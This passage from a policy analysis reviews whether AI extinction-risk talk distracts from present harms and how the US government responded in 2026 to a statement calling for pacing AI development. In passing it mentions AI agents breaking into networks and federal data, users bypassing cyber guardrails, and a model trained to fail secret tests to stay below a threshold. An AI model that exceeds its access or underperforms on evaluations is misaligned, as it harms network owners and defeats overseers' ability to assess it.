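They found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they had money and access long before anyone signed a statement. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. In 2024, Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk.

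These are good replies to the claim that present harms have dropped off the agenda, but a list of bills that passed doesn't show how many more would have passed if legislators had never heard of extinction risk. The same problem arises in crediting the letters for new laws. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible in principle and in practice. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers have reason to check their examples carefully.

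Critics can also point to the Bletchley Park summit, where the British government chose to focus on frontier risks. Swoboda and colleagues consider this focus natural for an international meeting, and compare the summit to a climate summit that leaves out air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, but a government can hold only a limited number of them, and bias and fraud are also international problems.

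### What the experiments tested

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

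Participants then rated the dangers. If extinction talk distracts people, those who had read about it should have rated immediate harms as less serious than the control group did.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2024) | February 1 | May 21 | June 13 |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
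| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The numbers are the changes in average rating among people who had read headlines about existential risks. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, which shows that participants absorbed them. The headlines did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm. If anything, that rating rose slightly, though in the third study the increase could easily have been chance.

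One result does favour the critics. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a drop of nearly 5% of the scale's range. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives even if none of the effects were real (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed significance at the 5% level, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. It was therefore probably a fluke, although the studies differed in that participants in the second rated one randomly chosen harm of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them.

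Across the groups, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely. So the experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

The results are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of such headlines, because participants read five items and answered questions immediately afterward. Participants also didn't have to prioritize. They could rate two dangers nine out of ten each, whereas a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first and a foundation has to decide which grant to refuse.

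Most of the critics were worried about those institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction: the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance plans can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible. Swoboda and colleagues point to steady or rising searches for AI ethics and continued funding for groups that work on it. This is the right kind of evidence, but both searches and funding could have grown more slowly than they otherwise would have. A proper test would track how much committee time, grant money and regulators' staff went to each kind of harm before and after May 2023, and compare governments that took up the extinction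 statement with those that ignored it.

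## What the US government did after the 2026 statement

The US government was already working on AI when the pacing statement came out on July 28, 2026, and would have kept issuing orders and holding meetings without it, so judging the statement's effect requires knowing where federal policy stood the day before. The signers asked Washington to build on "work already underway". They appear to have meant an executive order that President Trump had signed eight weeks earlier.

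### The order of June 2

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about cyber defence. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks. It also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

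Only section 3 deals with the release of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber-defence agency 60 days to produce two things. The first was a classified set of tests of how well a model can hack, with a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate it a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

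1. ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. help to choose those partners, who would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer who gave the government one day would still be within the terms. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump also specified that section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model.

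The order could plausibly serve as a foundation for pacing, since it gets officials used to testing models and companies used to having their models tested. But for pacing, it measures the wrong thing at the wrong time. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research would fall below the threshold, even though this kind of model worried the signers most.

To illustrate the timing problem, suppose a company finishes a model on January 1, uses it for its own research, and plans to give it to trusted partners on May 1. The government might first get access on April 1. If the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the company would by then have done four and a half months' work in three months. The company could consult the government earlier but would not have to.

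### The action against Anthropic's models

The administration had promised not to require licences, but it could still stop a release through export controls. On June 12, ten days after the promise, the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw both until July 1. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that officials feared users could get around the models' cybersecurity guardrails. They turned to export law because the United States has no safety law specific to AI.

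Lawfare later called the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description of what a company has to worry about, although a real licensing system would include published criteria and a way to appeal.

The episode shows that the government did not need the pacing statement's signers to persuade it that a frontier model could be dangerous. It also shows the limit of the power the government used, because an order about who may access a finished model does not by itself stop the developer from using that model to build the next one.

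### The first replies

The day after the statement was published, Sam Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. This is the earliest publicly described contact with the White House on the subject. His account shows that OpenAI raised the issue, but it is much weaker evidence that the officials agreed, and their public comments over the following weeks suggest that they did not.

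Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, responded to the statement by pointing to his own bill. This clearly links the statement to legislation, but Lieu already had the bill and used the statement as an argument for it.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August with a letter demanding a pause. He cited the companies' own scientists, so the statement clearly influenced what he wrote. His threat that the Senate would act was less credible, because he could not have brought a bill to a vote without the Republicans who controlled the chamber.

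Lieu and Sanders are the clearest cases of federal politicians linking their own actions to the statement, but neither could commit the government to anything. Evidence of a letter's influence commonly has this weakness, because the people who quote a petition most warmly are often those who already agreed with it and lack the power to grant it.

### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

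The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August, shortly after the statement appeared, but the two can have had little connection because the June order had already set the framework's deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives July 2 as the date of the order's 30-day deadlines, so the 60-day deadline for the framework fell on August 1. Officials had therefore been working toward that date for eight weeks when the signers published the statement.

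The method used above for the 2023 letters illustrates how little credit is left for the statement. If the framework had a 90% chance of being ready in August without the statement and a 91% chance with it, the chance that the statement made the difference would be 1/91, or about 1%.

The signers also could not see whether the resulting framework was useful to them. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not released it as of September 10. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described a letter from more than two dozen organisations on the left and right urging the White House to release the framework. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

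The June order classified only the testing process. The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass, or to fail in a way that kept it below the threshold, and a criminal could learn which attacks the government fears. The framework is a separate item in the same section. It includes confidentiality rules for the models that companies hand over, but nothing in the order requires officials to keep the terms of participation secret.

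The secrecy matters more for pacing than for cybersecurity. A private arrangement between one lab and the NSA may work well for finding dangerous software flaws. But pacing depends on each lab being confident that its rivals are keeping to the same limit. A lab cannot be confident of that if it has not read the terms and does not know whether its rivals have taken the tests, and a foreign government would know even less.

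The order didn't direct officials to put anything closer to pacing into the framework, and a secret limit on AI research would fit badly with everything the president said in September. But outsiders can't rule it out, because the framework is unpublished.

### September 13 and 14

Trump responded to the idea of a slowdown on September 13 at his golf resort in Ireland, saying the warnings were exaggerated and blaming unspecified "negative forces" for raising them. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium in television remarks the same day. Johnson feared that an emergency session of Congress to regulate AI would make the US lose the race to China, and he wanted AI companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

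Both men were responding to the essay Dario Amodei had published the day before, so their remarks were not a rejection of the July statement, although their reasons apply to parts of it. Johnson argued against a moratorium and a hurried law, neither of which the signers had requested. Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", which on its own is compatible with developing tools for later use.

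The president was less accommodating the next day. In a phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, he called the concerns "a hoax" and promised that robots would not take over the world. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported that he thinks all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". That view is hard to reconcile with support for new governance tools, which are meant to work whoever is in office.

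### The administration's reasons

Officials gave three main reasons for refusing to slow the companies down: the race with China, distrust of licensing, and the liability that companies already face.

Trump told the reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and he wanted to keep the American lead. If AI is a race with a single winner, even a small delay could be disastrous, and an administration that believed this would be irresponsible to accept one. Johnson made a more modest version of the same argument, calling losing to China a threat to every American.

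This is a strong reason against a slowdown by American companies alone, but a weaker one against the July request, because the signers wanted an international effort for exactly the reason Trump gave. As the earlier arithmetic showed, the Americans also need not lose their lead by pacing, as long as Chinese labs had not automated their research. The administration could reply that governments tend to use the tools they have, so a later president might use a system for slowing American labs without waiting for China. A cautious person who cared most about the lead could reasonably prefer that nobody build such a system.

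The second reason, distrust of licensing, goes back to the start of Trump's term. He revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and six months later his *AI Action Plan* set out how to speed up innovation with less federal scrutiny. The June order opens with a refusal to stifle the industry through "overly burdensome regulation". Common and reasonable objections to a licensing office are that it can be slow, can favour companies with large legal departments, and is difficult to abolish later.

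Two of the arguments that followed from this distrust conflict with each other. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, his former AI czar, suspected the same leaders of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect them from newer rivals. The same rule can hardly bankrupt Anthropic and protect it. A strict rule might bankrupt the company and a mild one might protect it, so the sensible response is to check which kind the companies are proposing.

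The June action against Anthropic also weakens this reason somewhat. The administration evidently accepts that the government must sometimes stop a model from circulating, but objects to doing so under standing rules. Acting case by case leaves small companies alone and needs no new bureaucracy, but a company can lose its best product for 19 days without having been able to look up how to avoid it.

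Sacks gave the third reason when he reminded the companies that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. As the section on competition showed, the threat of liability does little to prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

In his reply, Sacks also admitted, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and he took this as a reason to leave the decision to the people who do. The right-to-warn letter had started from the same fact two years earlier but reached the opposite conclusion, that outsiders need a way to find out. If a presidential adviser cannot tell whether an unreleased model is dangerous, that is a fairly good argument for technical tools that would let him check.

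### China and the United Nations

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. This is the only step recorded here that directly involves another government, and these two governments matter most for the international half of the statement's request.

A hotline lets one country warn or question the other when something goes wrong, for instance when an AI agent breaks into a foreign network and the victim has to decide whether it was an attack. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but a hotline does not limit what either country builds or let either check on the other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit the number of long-range missile launchers until 1972. The hotline may have made that agreement a little easier to reach by getting officials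 used to talking, but it did not itself limit any weapons.

On September 23 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, spoke to the UN Security Council about AI. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, he argued that governments should avoid creating international governance structures that could constrain innovation. He also pointed to American work on testing models, coordinating cyber defence and prosecuting harmful uses.

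An international body with the power to slow AI research would be such a structure. Kratsios addressed the international part of the problem in a prepared speech, so his speech is better evidence of the administration's position on the July request than Trump's remarks in Ireland. Together, the speech and the hotline suggest that the administration will talk to China about accidents but resists giving an institution any say over development. A narrow agreement between the two countries, which Dean Ball thought would be enough at first, might still be possible on those terms.

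### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei and Zuckerberg signed in person. Altman did not sign; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. The accord's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI.

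Each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and make sure that it does not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
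4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The six questions from the section on requests apply as well to a government's response as to a letter. The June framework is included for comparison.

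| Question | June testing framework | September Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Developers that choose to take part | The six companies |
| What they have to do | Give the government early access to covered models | Run four layers of controls and audits |
| Trigger | A model passes a classified threshold for hacking ability | Training or deploying a frontier model |
| Duration | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Open-ended |
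| How to check | Outsiders cannot, since the tests and the framework are secret | An external auditor, who reports to the company's board |
| On refusal | Nothing stated in the order | No legal consequence |

The Accord's external auditor and board committee go beyond the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which a company could have met with very little supervision by its own directors. A board committee that has received a written warning from an auditor will also find it harder to plead ignorance in court, so the Accord might gain some force through the liability law that Sacks prefers.

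The accord otherwise has little force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company finds its own auditor, so Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators remains unanswered. The commitments that ANI and Mascellino describe do not include publishing an auditor's findings or sending them to the government.

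The Accord has a more basic problem as an answer to the pacing statement. Its opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", but the statement's signers had argued that a company cannot slow down alone for long, because its rivals will not. A company could satisfy all four layers while its research sped up every month, provided the controls kept working. If the controls stopped keeping up, its directors would face the same competitive pressure as before.

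The regular meetings are the part most likely to lead to further action. They bring together the companies that employed 1,116 of the 1,134 people who signed the statement at launch, along with xAI, whose staff were absent from the signatories. The heads of these companies could use the meetings to agree on a common limit on how fast they develop AI. But the terms in the two accounts do not include protection from antitrust law. Subscribers had sued four of the companies eleven days earlier and would presumably have wanted to see records of the meetings.

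Those at the signing disagreed about the Accord's significance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also welcomed the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

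### A new name for AI

Trump signed a second document that day, Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official material such as reports, websites and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term for now. Kratsios must propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider.

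The order does nothing to speed up or slow down AI, but its terminology could mislead readers of these letters. Until Congress adopts a new definition, the federal term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which is roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to something far narrower.

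A 2027 headline that the government "supports superintelligence" could therefore mean that it has bought office software. A bill to prohibit superintelligence that used the executive order's definition would be a worse mistake, because it would ban most of the programs that banks and hospitals use to make predictions. Lawmakers who want a narrower ban will have to write their own definition.

### The government's testing centre

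The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because it evaluates new AI models, it would be the most natural part of the government to develop technical tools for pacing.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, adds that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre. That dates the change in management to about April, well before the statement and close to the disclosure of Claude Mythos.

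By November 8, sources had described to the Associated Press an informal version of the same arrangement, in which officials at the centre had recently been asked to report to a White House office. The request raised concerns about their independence, according to the AP report that PBS News published as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News, described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

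Staff who report to the president's advisers may find it easier to get a warning heard, so the move could be seen as a promotion. But any agreement to pace AI would need a tester whose results people believe. A company that failed a test would have to trust that politics had not affected the result, and the Chinese government would have to trust it even more. Testers usually earn that trust through published methods and some distance from the White House. The centre appears to have lost some of both during the months when the signers wanted the government to build on its work.

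### Congress and the voters

As of mid-September, Congress had not attempted a comprehensive law on AI. Garekar found that its leaders agreed something should be done but had no firm plans. Proposals ranged from rules on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks to a ban on superintelligent AI. The midterm elections were less than seven weeks away, and voters were turning against AI and the data centres it needs.

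The polls in the previous section suggest that lawmakers had room to act. The poll that found 86% support for an off switch came before the statement, so the statement did not cause that support. However, the polls do not show that voters would choose a candidate on this issue. People can want an off switch and still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol, which would explain how a position with 86% support could fail to become law.

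### Marking the request

The request in the pacing statement has four parts: American support, an international effort, technical tools and governance tools. Each is assessed separately below as of December 5, 2026, a little over four months after publication.

| Part of the request | Best evidence that it was met | Evidence against | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| US support | Trump hosted the companies and signed their Accord | He rejected a slowdown and called the concerns a hoax | Unmet |
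| International effort | Incident hotline with China | Kratsios argued at the UN against new international structures | Partly met |
| Technical tools | Classified tests of hacking ability | The tests were not designed to measure the speed of AI research or verify a limit on it | Partly met |
| Governance tools | The Accord's audits and board committees; the voluntary testing framework | Neither sets a pace, and neither carries a penalty | Partly met |

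These marks are generous. A stricter reader could mark the international effort as unmet, because the hotline is for incidents and the signers wanted an effort to develop tools for pacing. There is a case for partial credit on American support, because the Accord leaves room for later laws, but that first mark still seems the safest of the four. Even a friendly speech might have counted as support, and the speeches expressed opposition.

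The government still has not met the request as a whole, because no step in the record is both international and meant for pacing. The four parts of the request belong to one sentence, in which the United States supports an international effort and that effort produces the tools. The hotline is international but isn't a tool for pacing. The cyber tests might become part of such a tool, but they are American and secret. The marks for the four parts therefore can't be added up to show that the government did somewhat less than half of what the signers wanted.

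### What the statement can take credit for

The next table sorts the same record by cause.

| Step in 2026 | What prompted it | Link to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing centre draws closer to the White House, from about April | A decision by the commerce secretary | None; it began earlier |
| June 2 order, and the framework finished in August | Cybersecurity | None; the deadline was already set |
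| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 12 | Fear that users could bypass cyber guardrails | None; it came earlier |
| Lieu's response | The statement | Direct, but for a bill he already had |
| Sanders's letter, August | AI risk, with the companies' scientists as witnesses | Direct, though he misdescribed the request |
| Trump's and Johnson's remarks, September 13 | Amodei's essay | Indirect at most |
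| Hotline with China, September | Concern about AI incidents, judging by its purpose | No known link |
| Accord, September 29 | Break-ins by AI models and calls from company heads to slow down | Indirect at most |

Accounts of the Accord give two causes. Mascellino connects the promise that models will not hack into other systems with the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, and the wording of the first layer closely fits those incidents. ANI's report says the summit followed suggestions from technology leaders that the industry slow down or risk losing control. By September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, Trump was already planning to call the executives to a meeting.

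If the statement contributed, it probably did so through Amodei. He signed it in July, and in September he published an essay with nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. More than 500 of his employees had also signed, which must have made it easier for him to call for a slowdown without losing his staff's support. But the reasons he gave for the essay were faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face break-in, and he would have had both without the statement. The White House would also have learned of the break-ins without it, particularly once OpenAI's agents had got into data held by federal agencies.
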